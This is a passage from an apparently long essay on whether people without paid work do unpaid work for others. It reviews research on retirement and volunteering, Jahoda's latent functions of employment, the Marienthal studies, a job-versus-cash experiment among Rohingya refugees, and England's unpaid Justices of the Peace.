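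The first task was deliberately dull. Participants listened to recordings of common Greek words, counted the vowels in each, and could earn up to €5 for 28 correct counts. Before starting, they chose who would get the money: themselves, a relative or friend, the Church of Greece, or a charity for the environment, refugees or cancer. Counting vowels alone on the phone offers no company or feeling of usefulness, so anyone who did it for a charity presumably wanted to help the charity.

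The second task was a lottery with a 1 in 100 chance of winning €200. Participants first decided how they would divide the prize among the same recipients. Then they took a banknote from their wallet and read out its serial number except for the last two digits. The interviewer announced a random two-digit number, and the participant won if it matched the hidden digits. This let people see from home that the draw was fair, which was important during a pandemic.

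The lottery is the main test of whether retirement changes people's preferences. Retirees have more time than workers but usually less income. They should give away a larger share of a cash prize than workers do if retirement has made them more altruistic, but not if they volunteer more only because they have more free time.

Participants past the early retirement age of 62 planned to keep €40 to €56 less of the €200 than younger ones, after allowing for a steady change with age. The difference is statistically significant, and large compared with the €52 that participants kept on average. Georganas and colleagues conclude that retirement changes people's preferences and "seemingly makes you a better person."

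That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The lottery measured how much of a prize people gave up, and that money could go to a son or a friend as well as to a charity. The researchers say that giving to relatives is ambiguous, though they report similar results when they compare money for charity with money kept. People may also have promised more because the chance of winning was only one in a hundred, so promising €40 cost them 40 cents on average, and because an interviewer heard most of the answers. Older people may need an extra €200 less than people with a mortgage and teenage children do. And the study compares people on either side of 62, whether or not they had retired.

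Retirees also put less effort than other participants into the vowel task, the experiment's measure of volunteering. The researchers attribute the difference to age, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't show retirees volunteering more.

Participants' reports of their actual volunteering are harder to interpret. According to the paper's main text, retirees were less likely than others to volunteer formally, though not significantly so, and about equally likely to volunteer informally. The appendix lists 31.5 percent for retirees and 21.1 percent for everyone else but puts a minus sign in front of the difference, so either the columns or the sign must be wrong. The paper's main estimate, that passing age 62 raises volunteering by about 22 points, could still be correct if volunteering otherwise falls with age. But it would then depend on estimating that age trend correctly from 255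 people in one country.

The researchers' best evidence is a check on volunteering in the Greek sample. They tried false thresholds at every age from 55 to 71 and found a large effect only at 61, 62 and 63. A real effect of retirement should produce this pattern, which did not appear in the larger European survey. Something does seem to change around the pension age in Greece, but it is unclear whether people's attitudes change or their circumstances do.

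### Old volunteers and new ones

Erlinghagen (2010) argues in *Volunteering after retirement* that researchers often exaggerate the effect of retirement on volunteering, and that people's earlier experience of volunteering matters much more. In his view, people who volunteered while working tend to continue after they retire, and few others start.

Erlinghagen's 2007 working paper, *Die Beteiligung an ehrenamtlicher Arbeit und informeller Hilfe nach dem Renteneintritt*, follows 3,291 Germans who were at least 50 in 2001. Among those who retired between 2001 and 2005, 9.4 percent took up volunteering in that time, compared with 9.5 percent of those who hadn't retired. Past volunteering made a much bigger difference. Of the people who had done no volunteering in the late 1990s, 88 percent did none in either 2001 or 2005, compared with 36 percent of those who had volunteered then.

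But in the same data, retiring roughly doubled the odds that people who had not volunteered before would start. Previous volunteering raised the odds of starting more than sixfold, whether or not the person had retired. So the working paper supports the claim that retirement matters less than previous volunteering, but not that it hardly matters.

Georganas and colleagues reply that Erlinghagen compared only two years that were far apart and didn't allow for changes over time that affected everyone. They tested his argument with the repeated European survey by taking into account whether each person had volunteered before. Earlier volunteering raised the chance of volunteering by 21 percentage points, and retirement still raised it by about 3. Among people interviewed in all four rounds, the figures were 23 and 4. This adjustment hardly changed the effect of retirement, which is good evidence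 against the view that retirement has no effect. But 3 or 4 points is less than half of the 9 or 10 in their main results, which supports Erlinghagen's complaint about exaggeration.

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Erlinghagen recorded whether people started or stopped volunteering, and his data had little detail about how much they did. A choir treasurer who goes from one evening a month to every Thursday after retiring would count as no change in his figures. Eibich and colleagues found that most of the increase in England, Ireland and the Nordic countries came from existing volunteers doing more. Retirement made English men who already volunteered 42 percentage points more likely to do so every week, though the plausible range is 8 to 77 points. For English men who had not been volunteering, the estimated effect was 3.5 points, and the true effect could easily be zero.

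In Central and Southern Europe, the increase in volunteering was smaller and came mainly from people who hadn't volunteered before. The United States showed no clear pattern, though retirement made American men who hadn't been volunteering 16 percentage points more likely to volunteer at least 100 hours a year.

Tanskanen, Hämäläinen and colleagues (2021), in *Does transition to retirement increase frequency of volunteering*, found that where people live also matters. They followed 5,744 people in 19 European countries who were working at one interview and fully retired at a later one. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (almost daily), volunteering rose by 0.14 on average, equivalent to one retiree in seven moving up one step.

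The rise in volunteering was 0.24 in countries where more than a fifth of older people volunteer, such as Denmark and the Netherlands, and close to zero in the other countries. Volunteering rose by 0.23 among the most educated quarter of people but did not increase among the least educated quarter. Religious people increased their volunteering more than others.

Retirees seem to use their free time to volunteer mostly where volunteering is already normal. Tanskanen and colleagues think social norms explain this, because people do what those around them expect. But the pattern would look much the same if retirees in some countries had fewer clubs and charities to join.

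The researchers also tested whether retirees volunteer to replace lost company. If they did, volunteering should have increased more among people without a spouse or children and among those who were close to many colleagues, but it didn't. The test for colleagues is weak, though, because 91 percent of participants named no colleagues in their close social network.

### Where the freed hours go

Even the largest of these effects involves few hours. Suppose retirement leads 20 in every 100 people to start volunteering every week, the top of the range for English-speaking countries, and each gives four hours a week. That averages 48 minutes a week per retiree, or 2 percent of the time freed by leaving a 40-hour job. With the 3-point effect from Georganas and colleagues' more cautious test, the average falls to about 7 minutes a week.

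Time diaries are consistent with this. Georganas and colleagues cite Office for National Statistics figures showing that British people over 65 averaged 13.4 minutes a day of formal volunteering. That is about an hour and a half a week, and more than twice the 6 minutes a day for people aged 25 to 34. The work is also concentrated among some of these older people, since one person who volunteers for a full day a week balances out several who do none.

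Leisure time grows far more than volunteering does. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in leisure and sports in 2024* (2025), Americans aged 55 to 64 had 5.3 hours of leisure a day, those aged 65 to 74 had 6.5, and those aged 75 and over had 7.6. The difference between the first two groups is more than 8 hours a week, several times as long as British over-65s spend volunteering. Because these are different people at different ages, the gap reflects ageing and differences between generations as well as retirement.

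Retirees seem to spend much of their extra leisure quietly. In 2025, Americans over 65 spent about 34 minutes a day relaxing and thinking, compared with 22 for those aged 55 to 64, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Americans age 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes* (2026). They spent 34 minutes a day socialising, slightly less than the younger group's 40. Erlinghagen cites research across several countries in which people spent more time on television and hobbies as they aged, but not on unpaid work for others.

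Many retirees do not volunteer. Georganas and colleagues report that about 79 percent of European retirees near the pension age had done no voluntary work in the past year, while around 12 percent volunteered at least once a week. In Germany, 71 percent of people already retired in 2001 volunteered neither then nor four years later.

Lack of time is not usually what stops retired people from volunteering. One of the European surveys asked people who didn't volunteer for their reasons. The share who cited a lack of time fell with age, and the share who said they weren't interested rose considerably after the early retirement age. People who say at 50 that they would volunteer if they had time may mean it, but many seem to give a different reason once they have the time.

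Much of what older people do for others, especially for their families, is not formal volunteering. Tanskanen and colleagues suggest that in southern Europe, where young parents rely on grandparents for childcare, retirees may spend more time with their grandchildren rather than volunteer more. This might help explain why volunteering there is so low. Most of these surveys omit this care, although it counts as prosocial contribution when the grandparents don't live with the grandchildren.

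Eibich and colleagues cite other research in which retirement affected how much time people spent on childcare, informal care and housework. But Georganas and colleagues found no increase in care for sick or elderly people outside the home. The case that retirees do a lot of unpaid work beyond volunteering therefore rests mostly on grandparents who provide childcare. Volunteering hours understate what retirees do by an amount that surely differs a lot between countries.

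None of this settles how retirees feel about their days. A diary can record six and a half hours of leisure without showing whether the person was content or bored. People miss social contact most after retiring, according to research that Tanskanen and colleagues cite, and the American diary figures suggest that retirees don't replace it with more time among friends. Older volunteers tend to be healthier and happier than other people of their age. That may be partly because healthy people are more able to volunteer, since the European studies found that volunteering increased after retirement mainly among people in good health.

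### Stopping early

Georganas and colleagues used each country's early retirement age in their analysis. In 2015 that age was 57 in Luxembourg, 61 in Sweden and 65 in Denmark. Their results therefore describe people who retired as soon as the rules allowed, and those people volunteered more afterwards.

The American results suggest that retiring early may affect volunteering less than retiring at the normal age. Americans can first claim a public pension at 62, and Eibich and colleagues use 65 as the threshold for a full pension. They estimated a larger effect on volunteering when they used only the later age than when they used both. However, the method's assumptions failed a test at 62, so the smaller combined estimate may be a fault of the method.

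From the mid-1980s to the late 1990s, Germany encouraged people to retire early. The share of West Germans over 50 who volunteered rose from just over 20 percent in 1985 to more than 30 percent in 2005. Early retirement may not have caused this rise, because younger West Germans also volunteered more over the same years, and older people were becoming healthier and better educated. The rise also continued after the policy ended.

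Some people who retire before any pension age are too ill to work, and in Ireland and continental Europe they often seem to leave through disability benefits instead of a pension. Others have planned their retirement and may have timed it to suit a project. The two groups would distort a simple comparison with workers in opposite directions.

People who save hard to quit at 35 or 45 are an extreme version of the second kind. Researchers can't use pension rules to measure how quitting affects them, because no pension rule leads some people to stop working at 40 while others continue. Even a good survey would mostly describe people with unusual discipline and plans. Lottery winners are a better guide to what ordinary people that age do with money, and most of them kept their jobs.

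### Going back to work

Some retirees still work for pay. In the two surveys Georganas and colleagues used, 6 percent of people who called themselves retired in one had worked for at least an hour in the previous week, and 14 percent in the other had done some paid work in the previous four weeks. Leaving these people out didn't change the results on volunteering.

Retirees may go back to work because they are bored or because they are short of money. *Labor supply after normal retirement age in Germany* (2023) found that retirees with small pensions were particularly likely to work. It also cites American research by Maestas, who found that going back was more common among people without an employer pension. But Maestas found no sign that bad financial planning or a sudden loss of money drove people back.

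Retirees who return to work because their pensions are small still need to earn, so they provide little evidence about life without that need. Those who go back without money worries are more informative, but the studies don't separate them well enough to show how many there are or what kind of work they choose.

Taking paid work after retiring may also keep people from volunteering more. In a Dutch study by Grünwald and colleagues, described by Tanskanen and colleagues, people who retired completely volunteered more afterwards, but those who took paid work did not. The Dutch researchers suggest that working retirees still have the company of colleagues, so they need less of it from volunteering. A simpler explanation is that they have less free time.

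## What a job provides besides pay

Retirees give up their jobs at an age when nobody expects them to have one. A 35-year-old who loses a job usually loses income and standing at the same time, and it is hard to tell which loss does the harm. Marie Jahoda, an Austrian-born social psychologist, thought much of it came from losing things that a job supplies without anyone planning it. She called the wage the manifest function of employment and the rest its latent functions. *Heterogeneities in the latent functions of employment* lists five:

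- a time structure for the day, the week and the year
- regular contact with people outside the family
- a shared purpose that goes beyond one's own goals
- status and identity
- activity that somebody requires

Jahoda regarded the non-financial benefits of a job as basic human needs. If she was right, unemployed people would suffer even if they kept their full income. The standard model of labour supply predicts that they would be better off, because it treats an hour of work as a burden that the wage makes up for.

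### The first Marienthal study

Jahoda's theory grew out of a study she worked on in her twenties of Marienthal, a factory village near Vienna. The village had a workers' library, workers' clubs and, according to Migrant Knowledge (2020), left-wing newspapers that people read eagerly. The main mill and its subsidiary plants had shut by 1930. A team led by the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld studied the village from November 1931 to May 1932. By then about half the workers were unemployed and three quarters of families were affected, according to the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study*.

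The villagers read less and met less often, although they now had all day for both. *Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, 1971) reported that loans from the library fell by almost half between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging for them. Most clubs lost members. When the researchers asked men to fill in time sheets, many could name little besides getting up, eating and going to bed. The researchers sorted families into four types: unbroken, resigned, desperate and apathetic.

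Many women in Marienthal had lost factory jobs too, but the researchers described them as unpaid rather than unemployed, because running a household on very little money filled their days. Housework gave them a time structure and kept them active without a job. This complicates the theory, because it shows that at least two of the five functions can come from elsewhere.

The other complication is that the unbroken families had nearly twice as much income per person as the apathetic ones. The researchers thought they could almost predict the point at which falling income would push a family from one type into the next. This fits Jahoda's explanation, but it fits equally well with the simpler one that hunger and worry wear people out. The study had no comparison village and no group with money but no work, so it can't separate the effects of losing work from those of losing income.

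### Paid work against equal cash in a refugee camp

To separate the effects of a job from the effects of its pay, researchers need one group that gets a job and another that gets the same money without working. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues ran such an experiment in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022) among Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, most of whom had fled Myanmar in 2017. The refugees cannot legally take jobs, and restrictions on movement make it hard to reach informal work outside the camps. At the start, 78 percent of the participants screened positive for depression, and the men spent about two and a half hours a day completely idle.

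The researchers recruited 745 people aged 18 to 45 who had not worked in the previous two weeks, and assigned their camp blocks to three groups by lot:

| Group | Blocks | What participants did | Weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 83 | surveyed neighbours about three days a week, plus a short weekly interview | 450 taka ($5.30) on average |
| Cash | 33 | a short weekly interview | 450 taka |
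| Comparison | 33 | a short weekly interview | 50 taka |

For eight weeks, workers walked round their block four times each working day and marked on picture sheets what fifteen neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours a day. The researchers told them that aid organisations would use the data to improve services. The money mattered to both paid groups because it at least doubled what a refugee could normally consume.

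The main outcome was an index combining depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, sense of control and sense of stability. Work raised it by 0.21 points relative to the comparison group. Cash raised it by 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the difference between the two effects is very unlikely to be due to chance. Depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations among the workers. They also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, where a wish to please the interviewer would not have helped much. Only life satisfaction rose clearly in both the work and cash groups.

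After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week at a wage that depended on a draw. Each worker first had to state the lowest wage they would accept, and the researchers then held them to it. Of all workers, 97 percent wanted the extra week, and 73 percent of those would do it for nothing. The researchers offered that last group 200 taka for answering a short survey instead, and 78 percent still preferred the unpaid work. Multiplying the shares gives

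0.97 × 0.73 × 0.78 = 0.55

so more than half of the workers turned down more than a day's pay in order to work for free. (The abstract of the published article by Hussam and colleagues puts the share willing to forgo cash at 66 percent.) Almost everyone who had wanted the extra week then completed it.

An unpaid week of collecting data for an aid organisation counts as volunteer work under the ILO's definition, so this is some of the best evidence so far that people with a lot of free time will do useful unpaid work. But the conditions were special. Somebody else designed the task, trained the participants and collected the results every week. The work took seven and a half hours a week, half of the fifteen that Keynes predicted, and the alternative was a day in a refugee camp. Some participants may also have hoped that the organisation would hire them later. The researchers tested this by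 giving half of all participants a certificate of their involvement, which did not improve workers' well-being any further. This is a weak test, because a certificate may not have raised anyone's hopes.

### Which part of the job helped

If Jahoda's list is right, work should have helped the refugees through several of the five functions. Hussam and colleagues looked for evidence of each function, mostly without an experiment designed to test it.

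The researchers found little sign that social contact explains the gains. Workers had about half a conversation more per day than cash recipients, but this difference could be due to chance, and the extra conversations took place on days off. Shared purpose did not seem to matter much either. Workers ranked themselves slightly higher within their community, but the difference largely disappeared after adjusting for how they ranked themselves within their family.

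To test time structure, the researchers gave some workers a calendar with all their working days marked and told the others their schedule week by week. The calendar made no difference. But every worker had some structure from having the job, so the result shows only that being able to plan further ahead adds nothing.

The evidence that jobs help by keeping people busy is mixed. People who had been more idle before the job gained no more from it than others, and workers reported spending their time outside the job much as cash recipients did. But the same worker felt about 0.1 standard deviations worse for each extra day since they had last worked, which suggests that the benefit doesn't come only from being able to call oneself employed.

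The evidence is clearest for status within the family. Participants ranked themselves against the person who brings the most value to their family, and workers placed themselves 0.17 standard deviations higher than cash recipients did. Men accounted for nearly all of that gap. Their ranking rose with work and fell with cash, while women's rose with both.

This pattern depends on what families expect, which could change in a society without jobs. A man who feels diminished by a handout lives among people who think men should earn. If nobody could earn, that expectation might fade, and the harm with it. Or it might persist for a generation and leave most men feeling useless. Results from an eight-week job can't show which is more likely.

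The results for women are less certain. Women made up 30 percent of the sample, and they took part only if their husbands allowed it, so they may differ from other women in the camps.

### The job guarantee in Marienthal

Ninety years after the first study of unemployment in Marienthal, the Austrian employment service tested the effect of providing jobs there. From October 2020 to March 2024, it ran a job guarantee, which offers a paid job to anyone in a defined group who wants one, in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. Kasy and Lehner helped design the programme and evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025).

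Every resident who had been unemployed for at least nine months could take part. Over the course of the programme, 112 people were eligible, and 62 of them formed the experimental sample. On average, these 62 were about 45 years old and had been out of work for more than four and a half of the previous ten years. After up to eight weeks of training, participants got either help finding an ordinary job with a wage subsidy or a job in a new social enterprise at the collectively agreed minimum wage of about €1,500 a month. They could decline the job without losing benefits, but nobody who received an offer did.

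Of the 80 people who had found a job, 45 worked at the social enterprise, 22 had a subsidised job elsewhere and 13 had an unsubsidised one. Participants' work included planting a vegetable garden where anyone can pick for free, supporting elderly residents and planning a bicycle trail. A 60-year-old man who had sent more than 600 job applications over three years began archiving the history of Marienthal for the local museum. This work was paid, so it does not count as prosocial contribution, but it did benefit neighbours.

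Kasy and Lehner estimated the guarantee's effects in three ways. They paired similar participants and drew lots to decide which of each pair would start work four months earlier, then compared the 31 people who had started with the 31 still waiting. They compared the municipality with a synthetic control, the method that Jones and Marinescu used for Alaska. They also surveyed long-term unemployed people in three similar towns without a guarantee.

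In the early comparison, income rose from about €890 to €1,280 a month. Well-being rose by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the estimate is imprecise because only 42 people answered the question. Symptoms of depression and anxiety did not clearly change. Scores on a questionnaire based on Jahoda's theory rose by 0.11 on the same kind of scale, one of the most convincing gains. The questionnaire's six parts are considered separately below, with scores reversed where necessary so that higher is always better.

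| Part of the questionnaire | Already working | Still waiting | Difference | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.20 | yes |
| Social recognition | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.14 | yes |
| Activity | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.11 | borderline |
| Social contact | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.09 | no |
| Shared purpose | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.06 | no |
| Time structure | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.05 | no |

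The largest gain, almost a third of the total, is in money, which isn't one of the latent functions. The second largest is in recognition, which fits the result on family status in the refugee camps. Kasy and Lehner conclude that the job had large positive effects on time structure, contact and shared purpose. Their figures support this only weakly, because each of these three effects could be chance in a sample of 43. But all three were in the expected direction, and the gain on the whole questionnaire was still there a year later, when they compared participants with people in the other towns.

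Participants' social lives changed less than the summaries imply. In *Universal Job Guarantee Boosts Wellbeing Eliminates Long Term Unemployment*, a short account for a general audience, Lehner and Kasy (2025) write that participants had more people they could rely on. A measure of social inclusion did rise, though the estimate was imprecise, but measures of social networks and number of contacts barely changed in either year. Altruism and trust didn't clearly change either. The researchers had expected this, since a few months of work should hardly change someone's character, and they treat it as a check on the honesty of the survey responses.

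The main weakness is that nobody got the same money without the job. Kasy and Lehner acknowledge this but argue that an income gap of 30 percent is unlikely to explain such large effects. They cite a review that found only small gains in well-being from cash in poorer countries and an American study that found none. The German trial described earlier, which Kasy also worked on, makes that argument harder to defend, because cash alone produced large and lasting gains there, including in people's sense of purpose. In *Welfare for the 21st century* (Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, 2026), Kasy and Lehner suggest that the two programmes suit different people, because most of the Germans already had jobs and could use the money to live as they liked, while people who had been unemployed for years needed the job itself. This is plausible, but no one has tested it by offering both programmes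 to the same kind of person.

The estimated income gain is also smaller in the version accepted for publication, *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026), at €102 per participant per month. If this estimate is more accurate, the job explains more of the improvement and money explains less.

An Austrian programme offered up to two years of subsidised employment to long-term unemployed people aged 50 and over. *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (2026) found that the programme raised regular employment by 43 percentage points two years after it ended, but had no measurable effect on health in the short run.

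### How people without jobs spend the time

The Marienthal time sheets were an early form of time diary. Modern diaries give a similar but less bleak picture of where the hours go. In *Time Use During the Great Recession*, Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis (2013) used American diaries to see what replaced the hours of paid work that people lost in the recession. They compared states where work fell a lot with states where it fell less, which is better than comparing unemployed people with employed ones, whose habits may always have differed.

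About 30 percent of the lost work hours went to housework, shopping and other unpaid work at home, and about half went to leisure, mostly sleep and television. Someone who lost a 40-hour job and followed this average would spend 12 more hours a week on unpaid work at home and 20 more on leisure. The remaining 8 hours would be split among childcare, education, health, job search and everything else, including any volunteering, so volunteering can't have increased much.

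Unemployed people have reasons not to volunteer that would not apply in a rich society without jobs. They are short of money, and volunteering can mean paying for bus fares and lunches. Many feel ashamed and may avoid the people who would ask them to help. They are also supposed to be looking for work, and most expect to find it before long.

Poverty and shame probably reduce what unemployed people do for others, but other groups without one or both of these problems spend their time in much the same way. The cash recipients in Illinois and Texas had more money, and retirees have a secure income and no stigma, yet in both groups leisure seems to have grown more than volunteering.

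Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2010), in *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day*, asked employed and unemployed Germans how they had felt during each activity of the previous day. The unemployed were less satisfied with their lives and felt sadder when doing the same things as employed people. But averaged over the whole day they felt about as good, because they spent the working hours on things they enjoyed more than employed people enjoyed their jobs. In the terms used at the start, many unemployed people seem to be both resting and drifting, since their days are pleasant enough but they are dissatisfied with their lives.

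### Would people work if they didn't need to?

Morse and Weiss (1955) asked employed American men whether they would go on working if they inherited enough money to live comfortably, and 80 percent said they would. Interviewers for the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, have asked workers a similar question since the 1970s, and about 70 percent have usually said they would continue. When Gallup asked workers in 2013 what they would do if they won $10 million in a lottery, about two thirds said they would keep working, though many of them wanted a different job.

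These answers are steady, but it is less clear how well they predict what people would do. "Continue to work" could mean keeping the same job at 40 hours a week or helping in a friend's bookshop on Saturdays. People may also say yes because it sounds respectable. Lottery studies can't settle the question, because most winners kept working but few had won enough to live on for life.

Pensions match the question more closely because they provide an income for life. As described earlier, many English men retire as soon as they reach the state pension age. Some of them are ill or have employers who want them gone, and a man of 65 has less to look forward to at work than one of 35. But if three quarters of people really wanted to work regardless of money, fewer men should retire as soon as they can draw a pension. People's answers may well reflect what is normal at their age. A 40-year-old may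 say he would keep working partly because everyone he knows works, then retire at 65 partly because the people he knows have retired.

Unlike workers who imagine being rich in a survey, the refugees gave answers that had consequences. Those who said they would work for nothing could actually be asked to do so, and they turned up. They had also just done the job for eight weeks, so they knew what they were agreeing to.

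### Do people need a job, or only what it supplies?

Jahoda accepted that other institutions can supply some of the five functions. A church gives people contact and purpose, and a school structures children's time. But she thought no other institution combined all five with a reason to take part as compelling as the need to earn a living. Someone who needs wages to pay the rent will go to work on days when they would skip choir practice.

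The refugee experiment gives her some support. Hussam and colleagues point out that participants could have organised something like the survey task themselves but hadn't. They infer that being employed, and doing productive work for an employer, gives a task a particular value. I think they are right that something about the arrangement mattered, but the extra unpaid week suggests that the wage wasn't essential to it. By then the workers had an employer, a schedule and someone who checked the sheets, and most were willing to work without pay.

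Evidence from Germany suggests that recognition matters at least as much as work. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, followed long-term unemployed people who went straight from unemployment into retirement. They became clearly more satisfied with their lives, although they had no more work to do than before. Their situation was now called retirement, so not working no longer counted as failing. If the five functions were all that mattered, retiring from unemployment should have made little difference, because neither state supplies much structure or activity.

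Evidence from the Marienthal job guarantee points the same way, though less strongly. At the time of the first survey, people in the second group were still training for the jobs they had been promised. They already rated their social standing as high as the group that was working did, and higher than unemployed people in the other towns rated theirs. Only about a third of the people approached in the other towns answered the survey, so the comparison with them is shaky. If it holds, a recognised place in a programme can restore status before paid work begins.

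Using British data, Clark (2003), in *Unemployment as a Social Norm*, found that unemployed people, especially men, were less unhappy where more people around them were unemployed too. This suggests that losing a job might hurt less if automation took everyone's, but in Marienthal unemployment affected three quarters of the families, and the villagers still became withdrawn. They were also very poor, which may explain the whole difference, and they still believed that a grown man should be at the factory.

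An experiment could do much to settle the dispute by giving one group of long-term unemployed people a job, a second the same money, and a third the same money plus an organised unpaid role with regular hours, colleagues and someone who notices when they don't come. If the third group did as well as the first, that would show people need the role and not the employment. None of the experiments described here had such a third group. The evidence so far favours the view that a recognised role can replace much of what a job supplies, though it comes mostly from retirees, trainees and the women of Marienthal. It is much weaker on whether enough people would keep turning up to an unpaid role for months if only other people's expectations obliged them to.

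## Inherited wealth and unpaid public service

The refugees in Bangladesh worked without pay for only a week, but members of the English landed class did unpaid public work for generations. They lived mainly on rent from their estates, and their neighbours expected them to serve. From the fourteenth century the Crown appointed such men as unpaid magistrates, and they held many of the seats in Parliament, which paid its members no salary until 1911.

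Keynes thought most of the idle rich had failed at leisure because they had no duties or ties. A generation earlier, the American economist Thorstein Veblen had described a leisure class with many duties, most of which served to impress other people.

### Veblen on why useful work became shameful

Veblen, in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), traces the contempt for useful work to warlike societies in which men hunted and fought while women and slaves did the routine work. People admired the hunting and fighting and looked down on the routine work, however necessary it was. Upper classes later kept for themselves the occupations that carried honour, mainly government, war, religion and sport.

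Veblen then argues that wealth wins respect only if others can see it. When wealth consisted mostly of slaves and servants, the clearest proof of it was not having to work, so a rich man who did something useful with his hands risked looking poor. Over generations, people came to feel that labour was shameful in itself. Veblen repeats a story about a French king who sat too close to a fire and died of his burns because the servant whose job was to move his chair was away.

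Veblen used "leisure" to mean spending time unproductively, which can be hard work. In his account, a gentleman needs evidence of how he spends the hours when nobody is watching him. Good manners, knowledge of dead languages and well-bred dogs all serve this purpose because they take years to acquire and earn nothing. His wife and servants add to the display, since a footman with almost nothing to do shows that his master can afford to keep him.

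Veblen also thought that nearly everyone has an "instinct of workmanship", a liking for useful effort and a dislike of waste. Once wage labour had replaced slavery, this instinct made pure idleness look bad even among the rich. They compromised by taking up committees, charities and "social duties", which seemed purposeful without resembling a trade. Veblen called much of this make-believe, but conceded that it usually included some serious effort and that some of the people involved did want to help.

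Veblen's early history is speculative, his portrait of the rich is close to satire, and he gave no counts, but his argument can be tested. If he is right, rich people will take on unpaid work that brings rank or authority and avoid work that brings neither. His example was that a gentleman could sit on a charity's managing committee but wasn't supposed to know much about how the poor lived. More people will also want the title than want to do the job.

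### Unpaid magistrates

The county magistrates of England and Wales, called Justices of the Peace, ran much of local government. They dealt with petty theft and assault, settled disputes over wages and poor relief, licensed businesses, and looked after roads, bridges and prisons. *Justices of the Peace* (Besley, Bogart and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of the cases that justices decided alone, of which 32 percent concerned poor relief, 19 percent property offences and 14 percent employment. The work was useful and often dull, and it counts as prosocial contribution because it was unpaid public office.

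The justices received status and power instead of a salary. A single justice could decide whether a family got poor relief or a weaver got his wages. Justices also enforced labour contracts, and some used their powers to exploit workers. Higher courts could overturn their rulings, and the government could remove them, but it removed only about 100 between 1737 and 1757, when some 3,500 were in office at any time. Besley and colleagues take the low number of removals as a sign that abuse was rare. It could also mean that the landed class was lenient with its own members.

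Besley and colleagues matched the justices of 1680 to a 1673 list of local elites and found that 94 percent of the justices were aristocrats or other landed gentlemen. But only 27 percent of the people on the list sat as a justice or had a relative who did. Among baronets and knights, the share was 42 percent.

Many of the men appointed as justices never acted in the role. A new justice had to obtain a writ and swear an oath before he could hear cases. *The Relationship Between Magistrates and their Communities in the Age of Crisis* (Wallis, 2016) uses records of these writs to count the men who qualified in Somerset and Norfolk, and compares the counts with earlier estimates by the historian Norma Landau.

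| Date | Place | Share of appointed justices who acted or had qualified to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1727 | counties in Landau's study | at least two thirds |
| 1760 | counties in Landau's study | about 40% |
| 1794 | Somerset | 18% |
| 1798 | Norfolk | 20% |
| 1830 | Somerset | 36% |
| 1830 | Norfolk | 31% |

The figures for 1830 may be too low. Wallis also reports 148 active magistrates that year in Somerset, which had 296 appointed justices, and 176 in Norfolk, which had 395. That would make the shares 50 and 45 percent. On either count, at least half the appointed men did no work as magistrates.

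The number of men who served may have risen even as the share fell, because the lists grew so much. Somerset had 52 justices in 1680 and 268 in 1761. If 40 percent of the 268 acted, that was 107 men, about twice the whole list of 1680. The lists grew partly because political parties rewarded their supporters and partly because there was more business to handle. Either way, many gentlemen evidently wanted the title without the job, as Veblen's theory suggests they would.

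If two thirds of justices were active in 1680, the share Landau estimates for 1727, then roughly 18 percent of the listed elite (0.27 × 0.67) were active justices or had one in the family. This estimate leaves out men who served only in the militia, in Parliament or on the boards of charities, so the share doing some kind of public service was higher. But the figures don't suggest that service was universal.

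Jonathan Elford's letters show how social expectation worked on one reluctant magistrate. Elford, a retired businessman, had been on the Somerset list of magistrates for nearly 18 years without serving. He thought leaving a valuable business had earned him "a right to enjoy the remainder of his life in Idleness." He qualified to serve in December 1830, when farm labourers across southern England were breaking threshing machines and burning ricks.

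Wallis found that more men qualified during the food riots of the 1790s, the invasion scare of 1803 and the unrest of 1830, though numbers also rose whenever the Crown issued a new list. Gentlemen may have felt a duty to help in a crisis, but they also had property to protect, including their ricks. The historian E. P. Thompson, whose work Wallis discusses, argued that poor people deferred to the gentry only while the gentry met certain obligations, and rioted to remind them of these.

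The gentry didn't serve where they were most needed. Between 1811 and 1831, five to nine of Somerset's districts had no resident magistrate, and the worst-served places were manufacturing areas and growing suburbs. In 1831, one district had one magistrate for nearly 9,000 people, while another had one for 587. In London, according to London Lives' *Justices of the Peace and the Pre-Trial Process*, landed gentlemen became increasingly unwilling to act because there was so much business and people insulted and attacked them. Merchants and tradesmen increasingly filled the London lists, and a handful of zealous magistrates did most of the work. Gentlemen seem to have preferred to serve where people respected them, although they also tended to live in the countryside.

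Over the eighteenth century, lesser gentlemen and clergymen also took on more of the rural bench's work, partly because too few men from the great families were willing to do it. These newcomers usually had less land and weaker family ties to the places they governed. The richest families kept the honour of a seat but did a smaller share of the work.

Even so, the service seems to have done some good. Besley and colleagues estimate that a county with 1 percent more justices in 1700 had about 0.3 percent more people per square mile by 1840. An average county had 71 justices, so 7 more would have meant about 3 percent more people. Towns where a justice lived grew 15 to 20 percent larger than towns without one, and having a gentleman in the town was not enough to produce the same effect. The researchers argue that the justices helped trade by enforcing contracts and maintaining roads.

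The main risk is that prosperous places attracted justices. The researchers checked for this by repeating the analysis using only county differences that already existed in 1544, and got similar results. But they had to count every justice on the lists, including those who never acted, and population growth doesn't necessarily mean people were better off. The results still suggest that the work was more than the make-believe Veblen described.

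### Unpaid members of Parliament

The evidence on members of Parliament (MPs) is patchier. In September 1832, The Spectator published a table showing how every MP had voted on seven important questions, who had been absent, and how active each had been on committees. The magazine complained that voters couldn't tell worthless MPs from those who never made speeches but attended regularly, listened and voted.

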